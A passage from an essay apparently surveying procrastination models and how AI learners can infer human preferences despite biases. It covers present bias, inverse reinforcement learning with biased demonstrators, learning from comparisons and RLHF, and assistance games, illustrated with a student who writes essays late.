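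Suppose the essay takes either 2 or 10 units of effort on any given day, with equal chance, and the student finds out which each morning. She is time-consistent and wants only to keep her effort down. On the day before the deadline, she learns that the essay would take 10 units. She waits, because it will take 6 units on average tomorrow, and at most 10.

She can be pickier when the deadline is further off. On the day before it, she would accept any cost below 6. Two days before, waiting has an expected cost of (2 + 6)/2 = 4, so she would still wait if a day with a cost of 5 unexpectedly came up. Three days before, the expected cost of waiting is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. Hyndman and Bisin (2021) show in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* that the same pattern holds when costs drift up and down continuously. A time-consistent person acts once the cost falls below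 a threshold, and the threshold rises as the deadline approaches.

Waiting can therefore be sensible, but this example doesn't explain ten late essays. With four days available, the student writes on day 4 only if the first three days are all bad, which happens one time in eight. The probability of this happening ten times in a row is again about one in a billion.

If only one day in twenty is a good, 2-unit day, she still waits on every bad day, since the next day can't be worse. She writes on day 4 about 86% of the time, and the probability of ten late essays in a row rises to 21%. An observer who saw only the dates couldn't rule out this explanation, and the economists Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack have proved that completion times alone can't reveal present bias in a broad class of such problems. But under this explanation she would occasionally write an essay early, and the observer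 could check whether those days were unusually easy.

### Leaving it all to the last day

Good and bad days aren't the only possible reason for waiting. Zhang and Ma (2019), in *Procrastination in Rational Agents*, model someone who decides each day how much effort to put in, as well as whether to work at all. An effort of a on one day costs her

c·a^λ,

where c and λ are constants. If λ is above 1, long days are disproportionately tiring, which favours spreading the work out. If λ is below 1, the first bit of effort hurts the most. This might describe a student who needs an hour to find her way back into the argument every time she opens the file.

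In Zhang and Ma's example with λ below 1, doing the whole job in one day takes 0.4 units of effort and splitting it equally between two days takes 0.57, so it's best to do everything in one day. If the reward arrives only after the deadline, that should be the last day, because someone who discounts the future at all would rather put in the effort later, and the reward comes at the same time either way. But if a person feels rewarded as soon as she makes progress, she should do everything on the first day.

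The model also explains why some people never start. Suppose λ is above 1, so that cramming is very taxing, and the student is a perfectionist who gets almost no satisfaction from a job that isn't nearly finished. If the deadline is too close for her to finish at a bearable pace, the strain of any effort outweighs the reward, so the rational choice is to hand in nothing. Zhang and Ma suggest that under time pressure she would do better to lower her standards.

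These are real reasons for delay, but they don't fit the student with the essay very well. Zhang and Ma count any day without work on an unfinished task as procrastination. Someone who plans from the start to do everything on the last day, and then does so, is procrastinating by their definition but not by Steel's. The unaware student plans to write on day 2 and then doesn't. A time-consistent person in Zhang and Ma's model would have no reason to abandon her plan like this.

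The effort in the essay example also rises from 3 units to 13, whereas in Zhang and Ma's model the same work takes the same effort on any day. A time-consistent student would be impatient enough to prefer 13 units on day 4 to 3 units on day 1 only if 13·δ³ were less than 3, which requires δ to be below about 0.61. Each day of delay would then shrink the weight of an effort or a reward by almost 40%, and a reward a month away would be worth less than a millionth of its full value. It's hard to see why such a person would enrol for a degree.

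### What the students' records show

*Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* (Zhang and Ma, 2024) provides some evidence on how impatient real people are. Zhang and Ma collected the records of the New York University psychology students whose work Chebolu and Dayan sorted into eight patterns. After the semester ended, they had students choose between smaller payments now and larger ones later, and paid out one of each student's choices. Among the 84 students they analysed, those who discounted future money more steeply also did their seven hours of research participation later on average. The correlation was 0.28, so discounting accounts for about 8% of the variation in this average timing. The correlation between discounting and the day students finished was weaker, at 0.21, and not statistically significant.

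The most impatient student in this group treated a payment 30 days away as worth 88% less than an immediate one. That is a very steep discount, but still far too small to make a time-consistent student write the essay on day 4. Zhang and Ma also fitted a hyperbolic curve to the choices, and people who discount hyperbolically tend to abandon their plans. The correlation therefore fits present bias as well as it fits rational impatience.

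Students can also put off work for reasons unrelated to their preferences about money. Chebolu and Dayan simulated three mechanisms, one for delay as Steel defines it and one for each of the two kinds of delay they add. They then compared the simulated progress curves with those of the real students.

| Mechanism | Why the simulated student waits | What it reproduces | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
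| Ordinary discounting | Free time is pleasant now, and the course credit is a long way off | Work crowded into the end of the semester | If she feels rewarded on reaching seven hours, discounting usually makes her finish sooner |
| Steeper discounting of effort than of reward | She plans to start in two weeks, and two weeks later she plans to start in another two | Early, middling or last-minute work, depending on the gap between the two discount rates | The delays disappear if the reward is large enough |
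| Waiting for an interesting study | Interesting studies are rare, and she has time to hold out for one | A burst of work in mid-semester, or a rush at the end if nothing turns up | If she discounts the future, holding out is no longer worthwhile |

Only the student who discounts effort more steeply than reward keeps breaking her own plans. The other two behave rationally, but their records at the end of the semester can look just like hers. Some of the real students reported that they held out for studies that interested them. Chebolu and Dayan also found that early and steady work needed no special explanation, since a student who doesn't discount finishes as soon as she can, and one who finds long weeks especially tiring spreads the work out.

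They compared only the general shapes of the curves and did not fit the models to the data, so the comparison shows that each mechanism could produce the delays but not how many students it applies to. *Now or later*, which describes a newer model, fits individual students' progress in the same records. Discounting, effort and the chance of completing work successfully all helped to explain the delays. The discount factors inferred from students' work also correlated with their choices about money and their self-reported impulsivity and procrastination. The model therefore seems to pick up a stable trait, although steep discounting doesn't make the resulting delay a good idea.

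*The Timing of Suboptimality*, a preprint, gives some further support to the rational view. It attributes procrastination to the difficulty of planning with an uncertain amount of time. When people knew how long they had, they came close to the mathematically best strategy. *A normative account of procrastination and its correlates, consequences, and interventions* takes the same approach as Zhang and Ma's 2019 model and derives three patterns of delay for a rational person: starting slowly and then speeding up, working at the last minute, and not working at all. It also makes testable predictions about how immediate rewards and intermediate deadlines would change people's behaviour.

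Other findings fit this view less well. Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, measured separately how steeply people discounted future effort, rewards and punishments. Only their discounting of effort predicted how often they chose to put a task off until tomorrow and how late they returned administrative forms from home. This pattern is closer to Chebolu and Dayan's plan-breaking student than to someone who discounts everything at the same rate. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* adds that discounting models struggle to explain which tasks people put off and why putting them off often feels bad. The bad feeling suggests that people are not just sensibly waiting for a better day.

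*The Dynamic Nature of Procrastination* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of rationality, in which 611 participants worked at their own pace on a week-long online reading task. The researchers fitted two models to each person's progress. In one, people work out the value of making progress exactly, as a rational agent would. In the other, they estimate it by imagining how their future work will go. The second model fitted much better, which the researchers describe as "some evidence against people behaving rationally", although two of them, Zhang and Ma, had argued for rational procrastination five years earlier. The participants weren't necessarily present-biased, since people can also delay because they misjudge how much they will get done later.

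## The view that human error should be built into the learner or learned from data

If the student puts off her essays because of present bias, a learner that accounted for the bias could infer what she wants from her lateness. Under the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kd), with k set to 1, the four days' efforts of 3, 5, 8 and 13 units look like 3, 2.5, 2.7 and 3.3 on day 1, so she plans to write on day 2. On day 2, the remaining efforts look like 5, 4 and 4.3, and on day 3 they look like 8 and 6.5. If she is unaware of her bias, she waits both times and writes on day 4, as she would with any k above two thirds.

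But nobody tells the learner what k is, or whether the student is present-biased at all, so it has to infer her reward function and her errors together from the same behaviour. Some researchers write particular errors into the model of the person and have the learner estimate their strength. Others have it learn the errors themselves from data.

Even a rough list of possible errors changes what the learner infers. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1 in 10 that the student is present-biased and unaware of it, and 1 in 1,000 that she likes finishing late. Otherwise, she picks days at random. Suppose also that either of the first two explanations would make every essay late. After ten late essays, the learner assigns almost no probability to random choice, and present bias remains 100 times as likely as a taste for lateness. The learner in the previous section had only taste and chance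 as possible explanations, so it assigned almost all the probability to taste. However, the ratio of 100 to 1 comes entirely from the starting probabilities, since late essays fit both explanations equally well.

### Planning with a bias

Evans and colleagues built a learner that allows for present bias and false beliefs at the same time. In their model, a person values an action a that she would take d steps from now at

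EU(a, d) = U(a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of what follows, at delay d + 1,

where U(a) is what the action is worth to her when it happens. She chooses by the Boltzmann formula, so she also makes random slips.

To work out what follows from a choice, she has to predict her own later choices. The only difference between the planners is that the unaware one keeps counting the delay from today when making this prediction, while the aware one resets it to zero.

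The learner has to estimate the person's utilities, her beliefs about the world, her type (aware, unaware or not present-biased), k, and the parameter α that governs random slips. It starts by treating every value within set limits as equally likely, then updates on her actions by the same rule as before. The result also shows how the unknowns depend on each other, for instance that a strong liking for one option is plausible only if k is high.

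### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues tested the learner on walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. In one walk, a woman called Alice takes the shortest path towards the café, but turns off just before it and eats at the second donut shop. This route is strange whatever she wanted, because she turned away from the café, and the first donut shop was closer if she was after a donut.

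Present bias can explain this. Suppose a donut is worth 5 to her and a meal at the café 10, and that k is 1. At the start, the first donut shop is 6 steps away, the second is 7 and the café is 10. The nearest donut looks worth 5/7, or 0.71, and the café looks worth 10/11, or 0.91, so she heads for the café. When she is 1 step from the second donut shop, a donut looks worth 5/2, or 2.5. The café is still 4 steps away and looks worth 10/5, or 2, so she goes in for a donut.

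Beth has the same tastes but anticipates this, so she takes a 12-step detour that avoids the second donut shop. From the start, a meal at the end of the detour looks worth 10/13, or 0.77, still more than the nearest donut looks worth.

The learner runs this reasoning in reverse to infer Alice's preferences from her walk. If a donut is worth 5 and k is 1, Alice sets out for the café only if it is worth more than about 7.9, and she gives in only if it is worth less than 12.5. Her walk therefore shows that she prefers the café, but not by a lot. If Alice knows the streets and both donut shops are equally good, the only other explanation is that she makes very many random errors.

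A learner that allows for false beliefs can explain behavior in more ways. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. Alice may not have known about the first donut shop.

Evans and colleagues also gave the learner three walks by the same person, who ate donuts twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. The learner still put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. A version that did not allow for present bias inferred that she preferred donuts, and had to treat the detour as an accident.

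### How people read the same walks

Evans and colleagues compared the learner with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth, and lower ratings to a wish for variety, a liking for donuts and a liking for long walks.

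In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks without any background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The learner also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains Alice's route only if her utilities fall within a narrow range, like the one between 7.9 and 12.5 above. People apparently need some prior evidence of what a person wants before they attribute her behaviour to weakness of will.

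In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give this figure a 95% margin of error of 7 points, but with 50 people that is about one standard error. The 95% margin is nearer 14 points, so the true split could easily be even. An even split would still suggest that many people don't simply go by what someone chooses most often. But the result is weaker support for the learner than the closeness of 54% and 0.59 suggests. Also, 54% is the share of people who chose the café as their answer, while 0.59 is the learner's confidence in that answer.

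A deeper problem with this test is that Alice and Beth are invented, so the experiments could only compare the learner's guesses with people's guesses. If people are too quick to see temptation in other people's lives, a learner that agrees with them has the same fault. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

### Two systems and a kale smoothie

Economists and psychologists also describe temptation as a conflict between two systems: system 1, which is fast and automatic, and system 2, which is slow and deliberate. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives each system its own reward function. For a dieter choosing a snack, system 1 gives a donut 1 and a kale smoothie 0. System 2 gives the donut −1 and the smoothie 1. She maximises system 2's reward, but overruling system 1 takes effort:

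V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ·[r₁(a*) − r₁(a)],

where a* is system 1's favourite action and ψ sets how hard it is to resist. The donut is worth −1 to her overall and the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ, so she chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 2.

Now suppose she chooses today what to eat tomorrow. System 1 discounts the future more steeply than system 2. If a day's delay multiplies system 1's rewards by 0.6 and system 2's by 0.99, the smoothie is worth 0.99 − 0.6ψ and the donut −0.99. She chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 3.3. If ψ is between 2 and 3.3, she orders a smoothie for tomorrow but eats a donut today.

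Peysakhovich then simulated people walking around a grid with a donut and a smoothie. In one version, system 1 correctly predicts the person's later behavior. In the other, it assumes it will control every step after the current one. Both kinds of walker go around the donut to reach the smoothie when they start from the corner of the grid, but walkers who start close to the donut eat it.

Plain IRL inferred from these walks that both kinds of person like donuts, because its model allowed no other explanation for eating one. It reached this conclusion even with 50 walks from every starting square and the true discount rates. An assistant that relied on it would offer the dieter a donut when she would be better off with nothing. A learner with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked donuts.

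A two-system learner that assumed system 1 had foresight still got the order of preferences right for people whose system 1 lacked it. A learner that assumed system 1 lacked foresight made the same mistake as plain IRL when people's system 1 had it. So modeling a conflict between two systems wasn't enough on its own.

Peysakhovich also assumes that system 2's reward is the person's true reward. This makes it easy to say whether an intervention helps her, but it gives no value to the pleasure of eating a donut. Filan, who interviews AI safety researchers for a podcast, objected to a similar assumption, pointing out that people can care about living a long time and still eat some cake.

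### The list of errors is unfinished

Besides present bias, people misjudge probabilities, plan only a few steps ahead and underestimate how long their work will take. Psychologists have not identified every such error, and a learner that models only some of them may attribute behavior to the wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, consider it hopeless to know exactly which bias a person is displaying. They give the example of a graduate student who misses a deadline, and warn that a learner that attributed this to present bias might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing.

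This is a serious objection to writing errors in by hand, but it applies even more to the naive learner, which allows for at most random slips. An incomplete list of errors could still be an improvement, but Peysakhovich's mismatched models suggest that this depends on the details, since one helped and the other did not.

Shah and colleagues had the learner work out the person's errors itself. Their learner has an estimate of the person's reward function and a neural network that models her planning. The network takes a task and a reward function as inputs and produces a policy, errors included. The learner can adjust the network until its policies match her behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward instead.

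If it may adjust both freely, it can match the behaviour with a completely wrong reward, because someone who does the best thing for one reward acts just like someone who does the worst thing for its opposite. Shah and colleagues therefore needed two assumptions. The first is that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. For the second, they tried two alternatives:

- **Some rewards are known.** The learner first sees tasks in which it knows what the person wants, and trains the network on those. It then freezes the network and infers her rewards in the remaining tasks.
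- **The person is close to optimal.** The learner first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner on simulated tasks. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour, starting from there.

To use known rewards with the student, researchers could pay her a fixed sum to finish a set of puzzles on any of four days, and make the puzzles harder each day. If she still finished on the fourth day, the network would learn that she puts things off even when she gains nothing by it. The learner could then interpret her late essays in the same way. But she may put off essays without putting off puzzles, and Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. It is also hard to know exactly how much someone values a payment. Filan suggests paying in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth twice as much as one to anybody who maximises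 expected utility. But someone who misjudges probabilities may not value them that way.

The other alternative suits the student poorly, since she is nowhere near optimal if we judge by effort.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. They simulated a perfect planner and five biased ones: two present-biased planners, one aware of its bias and one unaware, a short-sighted planner, and two that were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. They also made a version of each that made random mistakes. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator. When some rewards were known, it was given the rewards for 7,000 demonstrations and inferred them for the other 1,000.

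The researchers then had a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum possible true reward it collected. The first four methods in the table used a neural network as the planner. The fifth replaced the network with an exact calculation and assumed the demonstrator chose almost perfectly.

| Demonstrator | Network, perfect choice assumed | Network, Boltzmann choice assumed | Network, some rewards known | Network, near-optimal start | Exact calculation |
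|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Unaware, no slips | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Unaware, with slips | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Random slips only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

Learning the errors did best on average among the methods that used a network. The learner scored 2.6% without either form of the second assumption.

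The exact calculation also did very well with the unaware planner who never slipped, although it didn't account for present bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can assume perfect choice and still do well enough if the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, since a perfect planner can then go there and stay. This wouldn't help with the student, who never finishes an essay on the best day.

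The researchers wrote that the benefit of learning the errors was "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network. But they measured this loss with a perfect demonstrator, for whom the exact calculation's assumption was correct. Over all twelve demonstrators, the exact calculation scored lower on average than either learning method, because it did badly with most of those that made errors. An exact calculation that assumed Boltzmann choice might have compared better with the learning methods. Shah told Filan that anyone willing to assume Boltzmann choice wouldn't need the network and would do better without it.

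All the demonstrators were simulated, and 8,000 demonstrations is far more than anyone is likely to collect from one person. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases.

By the time of the interview, Shah had become more sceptical of the project's aim. He had started the project because he expected a superintelligent system to maximise some utility function and wanted to give it the right one, but he no longer found this convincing. He was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work, and he was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI. He preferred a system that tries to help by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with people. Watching people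 would make up much less than a fifth of what it did.

He had also come to find the Boltzmann model fairly reasonable, although he agreed that it would interpret a systematic mistake as something the person wanted.

### Limits on thinking, attention and memory

More recently, researchers have looked to the causes of human error for a middle ground between building errors into the learner and learning them from data. Many mistakes may come from a few limits on how much a person can work out, notice or remember. If so, a learner could estimate those limits instead of going through a list of biases. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* that cognitive scientists now have general theories of this kind, which earlier researchers lacked.

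*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) models a limit on planning. A chess player is much more likely to miss a checkmate eight moves away than one on the next move, even though both would win the game. The Boltzmann model misses this difference because it bases the chance of a mistake on how much worse the mistake is than the best option. Jacob and colleagues instead assume that people search for a good option and stop at some point, and their learner estimates how long they search. Estimating this takes little extra computation, because a search of twenty steps includes all the shorter ones.

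Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze where each exit had a different reward. The learner recovered the agents' search limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. They think the remaining prediction errors came entirely from mistakes in the rewards it inferred, which would mean it learned the agents' search limits better than their preferences.

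They also used records of real people playing 948 online games. In each game, a speaker saw three colours and described one so that a listener could pick it out. The game assigned the colour to describe, so the researchers could check the learner's answers. When they grouped players by skill, the learner identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann model and 83.3% for a model that took the words literally. When they grouped games by difficulty, the learner's accuracy was 82.7%, lower than that of both other models.

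In chess, a model that estimates how long each player searches predicted 44.2% of moves with players grouped by rating, compared with 43.8% for the best rival method. The estimated length of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, which suggests that it measures something real. But the model assumed that every player was trying to win, so it did not have to infer what players valued.

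Banerjee and colleagues model a limit on attention. A driver who doesn't notice a patch of ice will drive over it, and a naive learner might infer that she likes driving on ice. In their model, she forms a simplified picture of the road with only some of the objects on it. The value of a picture is how well she would do if she acted on it, minus one point for each object in it. She may also have habits of attention, such as a tendency to overlook ice if she learned to drive in southern California.

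In one experiment, a learner estimated the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid, using 125 drives to estimate each driver's habits. It did well for ice and traffic cones but worse for parked cars. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car, so they had good reason to notice parked cars even if they habitually overlooked them, and this made the habits that could do the most harm the hardest to detect.

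In a separate test, standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was given 100 drives by a driver who tended to overlook ice. It was allowed to explain them by adding a reward for driving on ice, assuming more random errors and changing the discount factor. The driver had driven over two patches of ice about equally often, but the best policy IRL could find used mainly one of them and sometimes missed the destination.

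The learner also worked in a realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company. It needed about 12 minutes of driving to estimate each driver's habits. These drivers were simulated, though the surrounding cars followed the recorded paths of human drivers. The learner was also given the simulated drivers' reward function in advance.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) do something similar for memory in *More Than Irrational*. Their simulated person has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and then walk to the matching end of a corridor. At every step, she forgets each sighting of the object with probability θ. If θ is 0.4 and she has to remember the object for three steps, a single sighting has a 22% chance of surviving. Looking four times in a row before leaving raises the chance that at least one survives to about 40%. Loitering in the room therefore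 makes sense for someone with a poor memory, even though it may look aimless. At θ = 0.7, she sometimes walks back to check, and at θ = 1 she guesses without looking.

Their learner keeps many candidate values of θ and, for each one, many guesses about what she remembers. After every step, it gives more weight to the candidates that made her last move likely. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to use these estimates. The assistant mostly left alone people with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told those with almost no memory which way to go.

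This is what we would want from an assistant that understood a person's mistakes. But the people were again simulated, and the assistant knew from the start where they were trying to go. Neither Banerjee's learner nor Zhu's had to infer what anyone wanted.

### Do these limits explain the essay?

A limit on planning doesn't explain the student's delay very well. If she looks even one day ahead, she sees that the essay takes 3 units of effort today and 5 tomorrow, so she writes it today. If she can't see past today, waiting seems to take no effort, so she waits until day 4. But then she would have no plan to write on day 2, whereas the unaware student does.

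Most of the damage comes from the student's false belief that she will keep to her plan. The aware student had the same bias without that belief, and she lost far less by waiting. The rest of the damage comes from present bias itself, which a learner would still need to have on its list of errors or discover from data.

Even a learner that accounts for a bias has to decide when that bias is affecting someone's choices. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with Davey (2018), Evans imagined someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. She may be giving in to a bias, or she may value living for the moment. Evans thought learners could make progress with regular patterns such as time inconsistency, but that it was difficult or even impossible in general to tell which actions come from a person's values and which from her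 biases.

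## The view that people should be asked as well as watched

A friend who wondered whether the party was a lapse would probably ask, and some researchers think a learner should too. They treat what a person does as one source of evidence about what she wants, alongside her judgements and her answers to questions. The simplest question is which of two things she prefers.

### Learning from comparisons

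Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games in this way. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The learner then looked for a reward function that would predict these picks. If R(A) is the total reward it gives to everything that happens in clip A, the predicted probability that the person prefers A to B is

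P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and α set to 1. A neural network assigns the rewards, and training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the choices the person made.

The formula implies that people almost never get an easy comparison wrong. But anyone can press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. The predicted chance of a wrong answer is therefore at least 5%, however much better one clip is than the other. The formula also adds up rewards without discounting, as if the person didn't care when things happened. This hardly matters in a two-second clip, but it would matter if the person were comparing two ways to spend a week.

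The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated robot called Hopper. People can easily see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, even though it's hard to write a reward function for one or to demonstrate one with a body so unlike a human's. After 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. On eight standard robotics tasks, most of the feedback came from contractors, and 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true score. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

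People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When they made all their comparisons at the start, the system learned to judge only the situations in those early clips. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to very long rallies.

Comparisons suit people who can judge but not perform, such as an art critic who paints badly. But each answer to a two-way question gives at most one bit of information, while a page of someone's prose reflects hundreds of choices. This may partly explain why, in Shaikh and colleagues' study, a model learned less about an author's style from 500 judgements than from four writing samples.

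Asking the student to make one comparison can reveal more about her than watching her write several essays. Suppose a learner has seen ten late essays and puts the odds at 970 to 1 that finishing on day 4 is worth an extra 15 units to her, rather than that she cares only about effort. It asks whether she would rather write on day 1 with 3 units of effort or on day 4 with 13. If she likes finishing late, she picks day 4 about 94% of the time, allowing for random answers. If she cares only about effort, she picks day 1 95% of the time. Picking day 1 therefore lowers the odds that she likes lateness by a factor of 17, to 57 to 1. Two more answers like this, about different essays, would bring them to about 5 to 1 against.

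However, this calculation assumes that her errors are independent. If she answers as she thinks a good student should, she will give the same misleading answer all three times.

### How language assistants are trained

Developers of language assistants now widely use a comparison method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, in which people compare written responses instead of clips. It usually comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict a large body of text and then trained on examples of good responses to instructions, which are a kind of demonstration. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a model can pick up human biases at any of these stages.

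Written principles can supply both demonstrations and comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own responses using a principle, and is then trained on the rewritten versions. Later, a model picks which of two responses fits a principle better, and these picks help train the reward function. Anthropic still used human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful.

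The people who compare responses for a developer are usually not the people who will use the assistant. The developer can learn something from their choices about what makes a good answer in general, but little about whether a particular student likes working at the last minute. The assistant has to learn that from her while helping her.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formal model of a machine that can ask people what they want as well as watch them. They started from a flaw in the simpler plan of inferring a person's reward function and giving it to a robot. A robot that watched a person every morning might infer that she wants coffee, and under this plan it would then want coffee itself, when it should make coffee for her.

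They describe the situation as a game with two players, a person and a machine, who receive the same reward:

R(s, h, m; w),

where s is the state of the world, h is the person's action, m is the machine's action and w stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows w. The machine starts with a probability for each possible w and updates it as it sees what she does. Both players try to maximise the total discounted reward. Researchers now call this kind of problem an *assistance game*. Nobody has to program the machine to ask questions, because it earns more if it finds out what she wants. For the same reason, the person has an incentive to teach it.

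One of their examples shows how teaching differs from ordinary behaviour. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a machine makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth w to her and a staple 1 − w. Suppose w is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the machine, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 in total. A machine that assumed she was doing what was best would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the machine learns that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

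She should make one of each whenever that gives a higher total than making two of the same kind. If she prefers staples, the condition is

1 + 50 > 2(1 − w) + 90(1 − w),

which means that w is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit is about 0.55. A learner that expects her to act as if nobody were watching would misread her, since it expects one of each only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a grid. With 500 randomly chosen reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than those that simply collected the most reward. Hadfield-Menell suggested on the podcast AXRP that most people would act differently if they knew a robot was learning from them. If the student knew her calendar assistant was learning from her habits, she might write one essay early just to correct it.

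### Asking on day 1

Suppose the assistant is unsure whether the student likes finishing late. On the morning of day 1, it can stay silent, remind her to write, or ask whether she would like a reminder. Suppose also that she writes that day if reminded and on day 4 otherwise. If she cares only about effort, a reminder leaves her 10 units better off. If finishing on day 4 is worth an extra 15 units to her, a reminder leaves her 5 units worse off. A question is a small nuisance that leaves her half a unit worse off. For now, suppose that she answers it truthfully.

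Let p be the assistant's probability that she cares only about effort.

| Action | Expected benefit to her | If p = 0.001 | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remind her | 10p − 5(1 − p) | −4.99 | 2.5 | 9.85 |
| Ask first | 10p − 0.5 | −0.49 | 4.5 | 9.4 |

Asking is best when p is between 0.05 and 0.9. But a learner that has seen ten late essays and can explain them only by taste or chance puts p at about 0.001, so it stays silent because a question seems like a waste of her time. The learner that allowed for present bias reached odds of 100 to 1 against a taste for lateness, so its p is about 0.99 and it reminds her without asking. A machine asks only if its model of the person leaves it unsure, and a bad model can make it confident for no good reason. An assistant built on a language model would have explanations other than taste or chance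 to start from, since its training text contains plenty about procrastination.

*PACT* (2026) trains robots to make a similar decision. A robot scores 1 for correctly going ahead without asking and −1 for going ahead when it should have asked. A necessary question scores 1 − c and an unnecessary one −c, where c is the penalty for asking. If the robot is right with probability q, going ahead scores 2q − 1 on average and asking scores 1 − q − c. It should therefore ask when q is below (2 − c)/3, which is 60% if c is 0.2. The robot also has a daily limit on questions. This scheme treats all wrong guesses as equally bad, whereas in the essay example, mistakenly staying silent is twice as bad as mistakenly sending a reminder.

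### What an answer means

The student's answer may not reveal what she wants, although the calculation for the essay assumed it would. Suppose she is the unaware procrastinator, with β at one half. If the assistant asks on the morning of day 1, writing the essay the next day looks easier to her, so she says she would rather have the reminder then. She says the same on days 2 and 3. All her answers are honest, but she doesn't write the essay until day 4.

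If the assistant asks the evening before day 1, all the effort is still ahead and day 1 looks best, so the student accepts the reminder. Even leaving aside which of her answers should count, the assistant can't interpret either one without a model of how her answers relate to her wishes. It could still learn something by asking at both times, because a student who simply likes finishing late would have no reason to accept a reminder in the evening and refuse it in the morning.

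*AssistanceZero* (2025) describes two main obstacles to using assistance games. They require an accurate model of how people respond, and making good decisions while unsure of the goal takes a lot of computation. The paper introduces an algorithm for a test in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a structure without knowing what it should look like. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already made the computation exponentially easier. Their method also works without assuming that the person is rational, but someone still has to specify how the person behaves.

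Another difficulty is that people don't always know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still finding out which options they like. Help from a machine with an accurate model of how they learned made them better off, but help from one that modelled them as choosing well apart from random errors could leave them worse off than no help. A first-year student who has never started an essay early may likewise not know whether they would prefer it.

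Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as mainly a tool for analysis. He told Filan that designing a system by solving an assistance game would not by itself do much to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, because existing methods could not track uncertainty about goals well enough.

### When the answers are biased

People's judgements can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to timing. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A learner that treats errors as random would count a large majority for the wrong answer as strong evidence that it was right.

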